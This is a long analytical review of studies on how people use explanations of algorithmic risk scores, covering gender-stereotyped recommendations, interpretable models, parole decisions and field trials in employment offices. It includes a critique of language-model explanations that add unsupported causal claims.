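Noticing a sensitive input is useful only if people then override the right recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested whether people do so in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a study with 600 online participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies and used a model's recommendation to help decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The model was right about eight. Its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes: it labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

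One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words from a model that used only job-related vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that used only words that predict gender. These included pronouns and "husband", but also proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so all three groups received the same recommendations and differed only in the explanation, if any, they saw.

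Participants who saw the job-related words rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for those who saw the gendered words. Participants who gave lower ratings overrode more recommendations, with rejection rates ranging from 31 percent among those with the highest ratings to 52 percent among those with the lowest. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga puts the difference between the two explanation groups at 4.5 percentage points.

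The extra overrides affected correct and incorrect recommendations alike. Participants were right 59.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on eight of the 14, or 57 percent.

Explanations that showed gendered words made the mistakes more equal. Without an explanation, people wrongly labeled 41.3 percent of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9 percent of men professors. Seeing gendered words reduced this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, but only because people became more willing to call any woman a professor, including women who were teachers.

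An agency could see the same thing in its own statistics. If counselors lowered the risk level of every client whose screen listed "foreign nationality", the gap between groups might shrink. But some of those clients would lose help they needed, because the counselors would have reacted to the entry without checking whether the score was wrong.

The job-related words are more worrying. They accompanied the same recommendations, with the same stereotyped mistakes, but looked like legitimate reasons. Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants who saw these words corrected fewer of the mistakes about men, and the gaps between women and men grew. A screen that lists work history and missed appointments may similarly reassure a caseworker, whether or not those inputs carry information about sex or migration.

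When people could see that a model used gender, Schoeffer and colleagues found more resistance to its stereotypes, while Goyal and colleagues found more agreement with its bias. The most likely reason for the difference is that someone who dismissed the gendered words in the biography task had nothing left to support the recommendation, whereas the loan task showed gender as one bar among six. A loan participant could disregard gender, count the other red bars and still reject a female applicant. One person defended a prediction of late payment by pointing to the many negatives apart from gender. Welfare models also mix sensitive inputs with ordinary ones, so I expect caseworkers to behave more like the loan participants.

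### Clear models and missed errors

An agency might hope to avoid these problems with an interpretable model, as Amsterdam did. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

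People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They understood it but were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct these predictions than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layout. The difference between the clear and the opaque model then almost disappeared.

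Another possible remedy is to have people make their own estimate before they see the model. Participants in the third experiment did this, and those with the clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments, but an employment office could easily ask a counselor to record her own view of a client before she sees the score and its six reasons.

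People could see from the layout that something was wrong with the odd apartments, even without knowing the weights. A caseworker can similarly notice when a file lists a father who is in jail. But she is less able to spot a misleading proxy, because a client whose poor language skills raised his score will look ordinary.

### Warnings about bias, and judges

Some researchers have tried showing people a model's bias directly, as they make a decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 online participants grant or deny parole alone, with a model's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a picture of the model's ethnic bias. They measured fairness by how similarly participants treated Black and white men and women with identical criminal histories.

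Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the picture than when they decided alone. However, the recommendations were already balanced, and adding the picture improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. A random number generator, not a real model, produced the amount of bias the picture displayed, so the experiment measured how people respond to a warning rather than whether they can find the affected cases.

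Public officials seldom take part in such studies, but *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examines how state court judges respond to counterfactual explanations of a pretrial risk score. The objection in the title is fair, because a judge has to decide about the actual defendant, not a hypothetical one with a shorter record. A counterfactual explanation can still show how sensitive the score is to one entry, which matters much more when the entry might be wrong than when everyone accepts it.

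Research on explanations in general is not very encouraging. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-study suggesting that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments with mixed results. In some, people with explanations did better than people working alone, but it was unclear whether they had understood the advice or merely followed it. In many, explanations made people worse at telling when to rely on the model. Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions.

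Schoeffer and colleagues also mention that Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that explanations change how much people rely on advice when they make the advice easier to check. This would account for a good deal of the pattern. If a model flags an application because two addresses conflict, an official can look up the addresses. But "social integration subsidy: +0.32" gives a counselor nothing she could use to check whether the man will still be unemployed in a year.

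### Explanations written by language models

Software can now turn a list of attributions into ordinary prose. The explanation method still calculates the attributions. A program then gives a large language model the name of each input, the person's value for it and its attribution, and asks for a short explanation that a caseworker can understand.

Suppose the language model receives these invented figures for the man over 56, whose score is 70 against an average of 30:

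- age group, over 56: +9
- receives a social integration subsidy: +7
- earlier suspensions of a subsidy: +5

It might write:

> This client is at high risk because employers are reluctant to hire people over 56. He has come to depend on the social integration subsidy, which reduces his motivation to look for work. His earlier suspensions suggest he has trouble keeping appointments.

The paragraph names the right inputs in the right order and correctly says that all three raised the score, so a program that checked only those things would find no mistake. However, every sentence makes a claim that the attributions don't support. Employers' reluctance may be real, but the risk model received no data about it. The subsidy may go mostly to people too ill to work. The suspension could have come from a clerk's mistake or a few weeks' work in a warehouse.

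Language models learn from text people have written, so the reasons they add will tend to be the ones people commonly give. Radford and Joseph's warning about folk theory therefore applies here. The loan participants who decided that a women's college wasn't a good one had to come up with that explanation themselves, but the model would give this counselor one already written, in the same confident tone as the correct parts.

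A more faithful version is easy to write:

> The score is 70, compared with an average of 30. Of the listed inputs, his age group (+9), the subsidy (+7) and earlier suspensions (+5) raised it most. These figures do not show why people with similar records stayed unemployed.

Many caseworkers would probably find the first version more helpful, which is a reason not to judge such texts by people's preferences. Eiband and colleagues, cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that people may trust an explanation containing no information about the model roughly as much as a real one.

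A better evaluation would split the text into separate claims and look for the source of each. "The subsidy raised the score" comes from the attributions, and "he is over 56" comes from the file. "It reduces his motivation" comes from neither, so it fails. A second language model could do some of this checking cheaply, but it was probably trained on the same common claims about unemployment and may accept them. People would have to check at least a sample.

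The agency could also ask staff who know how the records are made to write a note on each input. They might explain, for example, that the office suspends a subsidy when a letter goes unanswered and keeps the suspension on record even after a successful appeal. The program would then instruct the language model to use only these notes and the numbers. The text would be more informative than a list of input names, and its account of the inputs would come from those staff. Someone would still have to check that the language model had kept to the notes.

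### From online participants to caseworkers

Apart from the judges, the participants in these experiments don't make such decisions for a living. In the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, participants spent about twelve minutes on the whole questionnaire and earned a bonus of five pence for each correct answer. They couldn't phone anyone, open a file or question the person they were assessing. Goyal and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for people with more expertise or for decisions with higher stakes.

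Caseworkers may well resist a model more than the loan participants did. When Zytek and colleagues gave screeners and non-experts the same cases in Colorado, the non-experts reported relying heavily on the model about three times as often. Explanations might therefore pull caseworkers less strongly towards a model's bias. But these were self-reports, and at least one screener in Allegheny County was wrong about how the score affected her.

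It is less clear that caseworkers would be better at recognizing proxies. They know more about the inputs, and a counselor may realize at once which of her clients tend to fail a language test. But they may still not connect what they know with the model's behavior. One loan participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, had just learned that the model was biased, and still didn't know how to find the bias in the charts.

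Experience with the tool could also make things worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see explanations for biased predictions may come to accept the bias as valid. They cite an experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations. Caseworkers may use a model for years, much longer than the brief use in that experiment.

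Disclosure would work differently in an office too. The loan participants learned about the colleges minutes before they needed the information, and the chart covered a single input. A caseworker might hear about dozens of proxies in one training session and not see a relevant case until a month later. The agency would also need data on protected characteristics to calculate the correlations, and it would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the model or the population it serves.

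## Field experiments in employment offices

The opening example comes from a trial that showed explanations to counselors as they made decisions about real jobseekers. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in a public employment service in the European Union. The researchers have published three analyses of it, whose findings seem at first to conflict.

### How the trial worked

The researchers could not randomize individual counselors for technical reasons, so they randomized job centers. The 79 counselors at three centers received explanations, and the 77 at the other three did not. All the counselors attended a face-to-face session about the system beforehand.

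People who lose their jobs have to register with the service to receive financial support. At registration, the counselor ran the model, and internal rules also required her to check an older model's rating. In the centers that showed explanations, she also saw the six SHAP entries. She then kept or overrode the newer model's rating of low, medium or high, and scored her confidence in the final level from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

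Nobody asked the counselors what they thought the entries meant, so the evidence about their understanding is indirect and comes from their confidence and accuracy.

### Familiar reasons and confidence

In their 2022 analysis, Wan and colleagues asked whether counselors become more confident when an explanation repeats what they already believe. They had no survey of the counselors' beliefs, so they inferred them by using a LASSO regression, the method behind the Colorado child welfare model, to find the inputs that best predicted counselors' final risk levels. They strengthened the regression's penalty until seven inputs were left: the end of a work contract, the social integration subsidy, age, earlier subsidy suspensions, the age groups 36–45 and over 56, and earlier long-term unemployment.

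For each jobseeker, the researchers counted how many of the six SHAP entries were among these seven. They could do this in the comparison centers too, by working out which entries the screen would have listed. The regression coefficients give these average confidence ratings:

| Entries among the seven | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

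The main result is the 0.284-point gap between the two differences, which Wan and colleagues describe as a relative increase in confidence when the explanation matches the counselor's own mental model. But almost all of the gap comes from the top row, where counselors who saw six unfamiliar reasons were a quarter of a point less confident than those who saw no reasons. Seeing four familiar reasons barely raised confidence.

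The gap also depends heavily on the comparison group. It falls to 0.078 if the top row includes jobseekers with one match, and to 0.028 if it includes those with two. Jobseekers with no matches were probably rare, since age alone accounts for three of the seven inputs. A 58-year-old on the subsidy who has been long-term unemployed before could match four inputs from only three circumstances.

Wan and colleagues consider the relative increase unwarranted. In their example, a counselor dividing scarce help between two people at equally high risk may favor one because familiar reasons make her feel surer about that person. This is plausible, but the 2022 analysis did not measure who received help or whether the confident ratings were more often wrong. A counselor who grows cautious when she recognizes none of the reasons may be reacting sensibly.

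### Whose beliefs were they?

It is doubtful that the seven inputs describe the counselors' beliefs, because counselors chose the final risk level after seeing the model's level and could keep it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the regression describes the judgment of "algorithm + human", but they assume this is close to purely human judgment.

The later analysis, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gives reason to question that assumption. It includes a regression of the model's high-risk predictions on the jobseekers' characteristics, and the nine inputs that best predict them include five of the counselors' seven. The subsidy has by far the largest coefficient in both lists. Some of the overlap between the explanation and the counselor's beliefs may therefore arise because the explanation lists inputs the model usually relies on. If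 so, counselors' confidence could have fallen in cases without matches because they were uneasy when the model gave unusual reasons.

Wan and colleagues also argue that counselors rely on fewer inputs than the model does. A looser version of the regression kept 62 coefficients for an individual counselor, 121 for all counselors together and 145 for the model. People probably do reason with fewer factors than a set of boosted trees, but a LASSO regression also tends to keep fewer inputs when it is fitted to fewer cases, and one counselor handles only a small share of them.

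Overrides are better evidence of what counselors thought, because a counselor who changes the model's level must have some reason of her own. Wan and colleagues identified the characteristics that went with changes in each direction:

| Counselors tended to raise the risk | Counselors tended to lower the risk |
|---|---|
| citizen of a country outside the EU | college education |
| from a Portuguese-speaking African country | was a student |
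| ninth-grade education | looking for a first job |
| no social integration subsidy | social integration subsidy |
| no personal employment plan | personal employment plan |
| no earlier long-term unemployment | earlier long-term unemployment |

One category of desired job also went with lower ratings.

Subsidy recipients usually ended up with a high final risk rating, yet when counselors departed from the model, they tended to lower recipients' risk. Both findings can be true if the model rated recipients as high-risk and counselors accepted most of those ratings but lowered some. In that case, counselors saw the subsidy as less of a warning sign than the model did, which is nearly the opposite of what the final ratings suggested they believed.

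The overrides may not reflect any opinion about the subsidy, because a counselor can't raise a high rating or lower a low one. Suppose the model rates 100 subsidy recipients as 70 high, 20 medium and 10 low, and 100 other jobseekers as 20 high, 40 medium and 40 low. Counselors change one rating in ten at random, and move medium ratings up as often as down. They will lower the ratings of eight recipients and raise two, but lower the ratings of four other jobseekers and raise six. These figures are invented, but they show that counselors with no opinion about the subsidy could produce the same pattern. The paper's regression doesn't rule this out, because it includes the jobseeker's characteristics but not the model's rating.

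### Knowledge or stereotype?

The model's ratings are less likely to explain why counselors raised the estimated risk for foreign jobseekers, since nationality is not among the nine inputs that best predict a high rating. The counselors may have seen local employers turn these applicants away, or known that a foreign diploma takes months to get recognized. They may also have applied a general belief about foreigners to everyone in the group.

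A true belief about the group would not be enough to justify the change. Citizenship was among the model's inputs, so the score could already reflect how people with that citizenship had fared in the past. A counselor who raises the risk score because foreign jobseekers have a hard time may be counting the same disadvantage twice. She is right to raise it only if the model underestimates that disadvantage, or if she knows something about this person that isn't in the file.

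Career counselors interviewed for *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* said a jobseeker's apparent motivation was a significant factor in their decisions. The researchers had no record of motivation and used people's reasons for leaving the register as a stand-in. A counselor who has spent time with a jobseeker could therefore have relevant information that the model lacks. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, found signs of this in Flanders, where counselors appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects. But stereotypes can easily influence a counselor's impression of motivation.

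The outcomes from December 2021 could help separate the two. An analyst would take everyone the model gave, say, a 60 percent risk. If about 60 percent of the foreign jobseekers among them stayed unemployed, the model did not understate that group's risk, whereas a figure of 70 percent would mean that it did.

The analyst would then compare foreign jobseekers with the same score, separating those whose risk rating counselors had raised from those whose rating they had left alone. If 75 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second stayed unemployed, the counselors had correctly identified people at higher risk. If the rates were equal, they had probably applied a rule about foreigners. Neither paper reports these comparisons. The results would need careful interpretation, because a higher rating may bring more help, and help may shorten unemployment.

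That possibility raises a different problem with treating overrides as evidence of what counselors believe. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) describes a public employment service where the risk rating informs which interventions counselors assign. A counselor in such a system might raise a foreign client's rating to get him onto a course, without thinking that the model had misjudged his chances. From the ratings alone, a researcher couldn't tell her apart from a colleague who raised the rating because he thinks that foreigners don't find jobs.

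The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 2024 paper repeated the analysis of overrides using only the centers without explanations. The LASSO model dropped the Portuguese-speaking African countries and the subsidy but kept citizenship outside the EU and the European Economic Area. The coefficients for that citizenship imply only about 6 percent higher odds that a counselor would raise a rating rather than keep it, though the true figure may be larger because LASSO shrinks coefficients.

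Explanations may still have strengthened these judgments. For cases in which counselors raised the risk, Wan and colleagues counted how many of the six entries came from the left-hand column of the table of overrides. Counselors who saw the explanation were about 0.18 points more confident than those who didn't when there were two or more such entries, and about 0.09 points less confident when there were none. The increase is a clearer sign of added confidence than the main result. For example, a counselor who raised the risk of a foreign jobseeker with nine years of schooling would have felt surer with both facts on her screen. But the analysis doesn't separate nationality from schooling or the other entries, so it can't show that the explanations confirmed a belief about foreigners in particular.

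### The college entry

The 2024 analysis turned from confidence to accuracy and looked for an input on which the model and the counselors clearly disagreed. In the centers without explanations, the researchers compared the inputs behind the model's predictions with those behind the counselors' overrides and found one, college education. The model linked it to a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counselors linked it to a lower risk, since having a degree was the characteristic most strongly associated with lowering a rating.

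The researchers then took the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk and compared the counselors' final ratings with what happened. They counted a final rating of high as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and medium or low as a prediction that the person would avoid it. The core of the analysis is this equation:

accuracy = γ₀ + γ₁ × exposed + γ₂ × conflict + γ₃ × exposed × conflict + γ₄ × risk score + quarter of the year

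"Exposed" is 1 in the centers with explanations and 0 in the others. "Conflict" is 1 if college education was among the six entries or, in a center without explanations, would have been. The interaction term, exposed × conflict, is 1 only if the counselor saw the college entry. Its coefficient, γ₃, measures how much more the explanation changed accuracy when it included that entry than when it didn't.

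The published coefficients give the following accuracy in percentage points, relative to cases in the top left cell with the same risk score and quarter:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| College not among the six | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| College among the six | +3.1 | −10.8 | −13.9 |

Explanations were associated with slightly lower accuracy in ordinary high-risk cases (3.5 points) and much lower accuracy when the list included college (13.9 points). The interaction is the difference between these two drops, 10.4 points.

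The researchers propose that the entry drew the counselor's attention to the disagreement and away from the other five reasons, and that she then gave college too much weight as a cause. Or she may have taken the entry for an obvious mistake and stopped trusting the score, much as the Colorado screeners discounted a whole score when they thought it was wrong about a child. Either way, she would have been more inclined to lower ratings she should have kept.

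She had no way to find out why a degree raised the risk. Graduates may hold out longer for a suitable job, or those with good contacts may find work without registering, leaving the service with the less lucky ones. The entry may also be a poor guide to graduates in general, because the model had already adjusted for age, work history and dozens of other facts. The researchers don't settle on an explanation either, but they include possible reasons for the association in their list of what the counselors should have been told.

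Subsidy suspensions, like college, were a surprising input. The model linked more of them with a very slightly lower risk. A counselor who sees suspensions as a sign of poor cooperation would expect the opposite, but the link makes sense if many suspensions came from short jobs that people reported late. The researchers did not count suspensions as a conflict because the counselors' overrides showed no clear pattern for them.

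### When counselors kept or changed the rating

The researchers also split the cases by whether the counselor had overridden the high-risk prediction. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives the difference between counselors with and without an explanation in each group:

| | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, college not listed | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept, college listed | −7.3 | +0.17 |
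| Changed, college not listed | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Changed, college listed | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from overrides. Counselors who changed the rating after seeing the college entry were much less accurate, and slightly less confident, than counselors who changed similar ratings without seeing it. Counselors who kept the rating after seeing the entry were more confident and, if anything, less accurate than those who kept similar ratings without seeing it.

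In centers without explanations, a rating that counselors changed was right 43 percentage points less often than one they kept, which resembles the Swedish finding that departures from the algorithm made decisions worse. The gap was only 16 points when an explanation would have listed college among its six entries. Counselors seem to have been better at choosing which of these ratings to change, perhaps because they knew something useful about graduates or because the model was weaker for them. In centers that showed the explanation, the gap for these ratings was larger, at about 28 points.

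This split is harder to interpret than the 10.4 points because the explanation could affect which counselors overrode which ratings, so the jobseekers in the two groups of overrides may not be comparable. For example, counselors without an explanation might change the ratings of only the most promising graduates, while those who saw the college entry might also change the ratings of less promising ones. The average override would then be less accurate with the explanation, even if both groups of counselors judged the most promising graduates the same way.

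The period also matters because many of the jobseekers registered shortly before or during the first months of the Covid pandemic. When jobs disappear, more high-risk predictions come true and more decisions to lower the predicted risk turn out wrong. Final ratings of high-risk cases were about eight points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019. The counselors' view of graduates might have served them better in an ordinary year. The researchers limit their finding to the time of the trial and accept that a conflict could improve decisions if the counselor knew something that the model didn't.

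### Small averages

The earliest report seems to contradict both later papers. In *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Their study combined statistics with qualitative research, and they also described a changing mix of trust, aversion to the algorithm and counselors' own rules of thumb.

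The confidence results are fairly consistent with one another. In the 2022 analysis, explanations raised confidence by 0.01 points for jobseekers with up to two matches and by 0.03 points for those with four or more, so one would expect a small average gain. Confidence fell by a quarter of a point in cases without any match, but this hardly affects the average if there were few such cases.

A negligible effect on accuracy can also coexist with a large one in a subgroup. Suppose that a quarter of all cases were rated high-risk, that one in five of these had the college entry, and that explanations made no difference to the other three quarters. The fall in accuracy over all cases would be:

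0.25 × (0.2 × 13.9 + 0.8 × 3.5) ≈ 1.4 points

The shares are invented, but a fall of that size would be easy to overlook. The two papers probably also measured quality differently. The 2021 report came out the same year the researchers collected the outcomes, so it may have had to rely on earlier or less complete data.

An agency could conclude from the average that explanations are harmless, or from the college cases that they mislead counselors about some people. If the subgroup result is sound, it matters more than the average, because counselors harm particular jobseekers by wrongly moving them out of the high-risk group.

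### How much can six offices show?

The subgroup result may not be sound, since the researchers assigned only six centers, three of them to get explanations. They could have chosen those three in 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways. Even if explanations had no effect, the actual choice would have a one-in-20 chance of producing the largest difference. A test based on the assignment therefore can't yield a p-value below 0.05.

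Wan and colleagues report significance at the 0.01 level because their test drew randomly from individual observations, as if each jobseeker had been randomized separately. Counselors in one office share managers, habits and a local labor market, so their decisions are not independent. Neither paper describes a correction for this clustering, so the true uncertainty is probably much larger than published.

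Wan and colleagues defend their comparison on three grounds. The counselors in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, experience or gender, though they did differ in how many jobseekers they saw each month. The estimates also compare two kinds of jobseeker within each group of centers, so having generally more confident counselors in some offices would not distort them. Finally, the effect grew as the difference in matches grew, and they think differences between offices are unlikely to explain that pattern.

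The last point offers limited reassurance, because the number of matches depends on the jobseeker. People with many matches will often be older, receive the subsidy or have been unemployed for a long time in the past. If the counselors at one center are particularly confident with older clients, the difference will grow with the number of matches whether or not anyone sees an explanation. The largest comparison center handled 13,139 of the 21,261 registrations in its group during the trial, so one office's habits could easily affect the result.

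The college analysis also rests on a single input, so it can't show whether conflicts between the model and counselors' beliefs are harmful in general or whether counselors just have trouble with this one. The comparison centers had similar jobseekers, which helps separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the degree. But the researchers assumed that all the counselors held the same belief about graduates, and some may well have agreed with the model and seen no conflict.

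So the trial is suggestive at best. Its results fit the laboratory finding that people took a red bar next to a women's college to mean that the college was bad. Nothing in the results suggests that experience enabled counselors to work out the pattern the model had learned. If they had worked it out, the college entry should have helped them, or at least done no harm.

### Four proposals

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* ends with four conditions for better communication between a counselor and a model:

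- Understanding: the counselor learns how the developers trained the model and why an input might carry the weight it does.
- Reciprocity: the model also receives information about the counselor's view, whereas the screen in the trial only passed information one way.
- Negotiability: the two sides can compare arguments and evidence, and look for bias in either.
- A shared reality: counselors find out what happened to the jobseekers, and where they or the model went wrong.

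The trial did not test any of these. Feedback would be the easiest to provide, because the agency will eventually know who stayed unemployed. Counselors in the trial received no feedback on the accuracy of their judgments, but the agency could send each one a yearly summary of the ratings she changed. A counselor who learned that most of the graduates she had moved out of the high-risk group were still looking for work a year later might reconsider, even if she didn't know why they were.

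Understanding is harder, because someone has to find out why a degree was associated with long unemployment before explaining it to the counselors. A guess would only give them another plausible but unverified explanation. Reciprocity and negotiability also require a way to record the counselor's reasons and check them against other cases, which amounts to a research project inside the agency.

Wan and colleagues also recommend training counselors in how the model works and where it tends to fail, and explicitly discouraging them from assuming that its explanations describe real-world causes. They would show counselors past jobseekers' characteristics alongside their outcomes, and have auditors examine the final decisions as well as the algorithm.

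### Predictions without reasons in Switzerland

A prediction can change what caseworkers do even without an explanation. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. The software predicted how many days each person would be unemployed. Each caseworker saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases, which allowed a comparison between the same caseworker's cases with and without it.

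According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), the caseworker entered her own estimate after the first meeting with a jobseeker. She then saw it on screen next to the predicted number of days, with a "job chances barometer" and a sentence that rated the risk of long unemployment on a five-step scale from low to high.

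The canton wanted caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with jobseekers predicted to be unemployed for 90 days or less. They hardly changed their use of training programs, sanctions and application targets. The jobseekers with short predictions lowered the wage they were willing to accept and found work sooner, with no sign of lower earnings afterwards.

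When the software displayed no prediction, caseworkers did not hold more meetings with the people they expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they were not picking easy cases to improve their results. They held more meetings only when the software displayed a prediction of a short spell of unemployment, and the difference was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. If a jobseeker with a predicted 60 days is still unemployed after 200, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker didn't try. In their model, the supervisor allows a duration of κp, where p is the prediction and κ is a measure of leniency. The caseworker expects a duration of b days without extra effort, and effort e, between 0 and 1, reduces this to b(1 − e). To stay within the allowed time, she needs:

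e ≥ 1 − κp / b

Suppose κ is 1 and a caseworker expects 100 days. A prediction of 80 days requires an effort of 0.2, one of 50 days requires 0.5, and one of 120 days requires nothing extra. If she expects 300 days and the prediction is 50, she needs 0.83 and may decide the target is hopeless. This would explain why caseworkers responded most when both estimates were short.

The model fits the results, but the trial contains no direct evidence about blame. Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors looked at the predictions, but they did not measure how supervisors used them. They also registered the trial only in June 2026, more than twelve years after it began, so nobody can compare the analysis with a plan made in advance. A caseworker who holds extra meetings with some clients may also take the time from others in her caseload, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

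The "easy" cases were not necessarily easy either. The algorithm explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. The algorithm's roughly 250 inputs per person included the caseworkers' ratings of motivation, self-confidence and the quality of applications. But for long spells, the developers had to fill in missing durations from administrative data alone, so the model could learn little from what caseworkers had noticed in those cases. Caseworkers were in effect responding to the label "short", which gave them very little information about the person.

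Caseworkers in Fribourg changed their behavior even though they had no model inputs to interpret, which makes the results of any explanation trial harder to understand. If a counselor changes a rating after seeing six inputs, she may have misread them, but she may also be thinking about how the decision will look to her supervisor.

### A trial in child protection

Arni and Körtner count a Colorado field experiment by Grimon and Mills among several studies in which algorithmic information improved outcomes. In that experiment, giving child protective services screeners access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. This is encouraging evidence for giving screeners a score, but the experiment only compared having a score with not having one, so it did not test whether a list of inputs would have added anything.

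An agency could test explanations in much the same way as the Fribourg predictions were tested. If the software showed the six inputs for a random half of each counselor's clients, differences between offices would no longer affect the comparison, and the agency could learn more from six job centers than the 2019 trial did. In a sample of cases, it could also ask counselors what they took an entry to mean before they chose the risk level.
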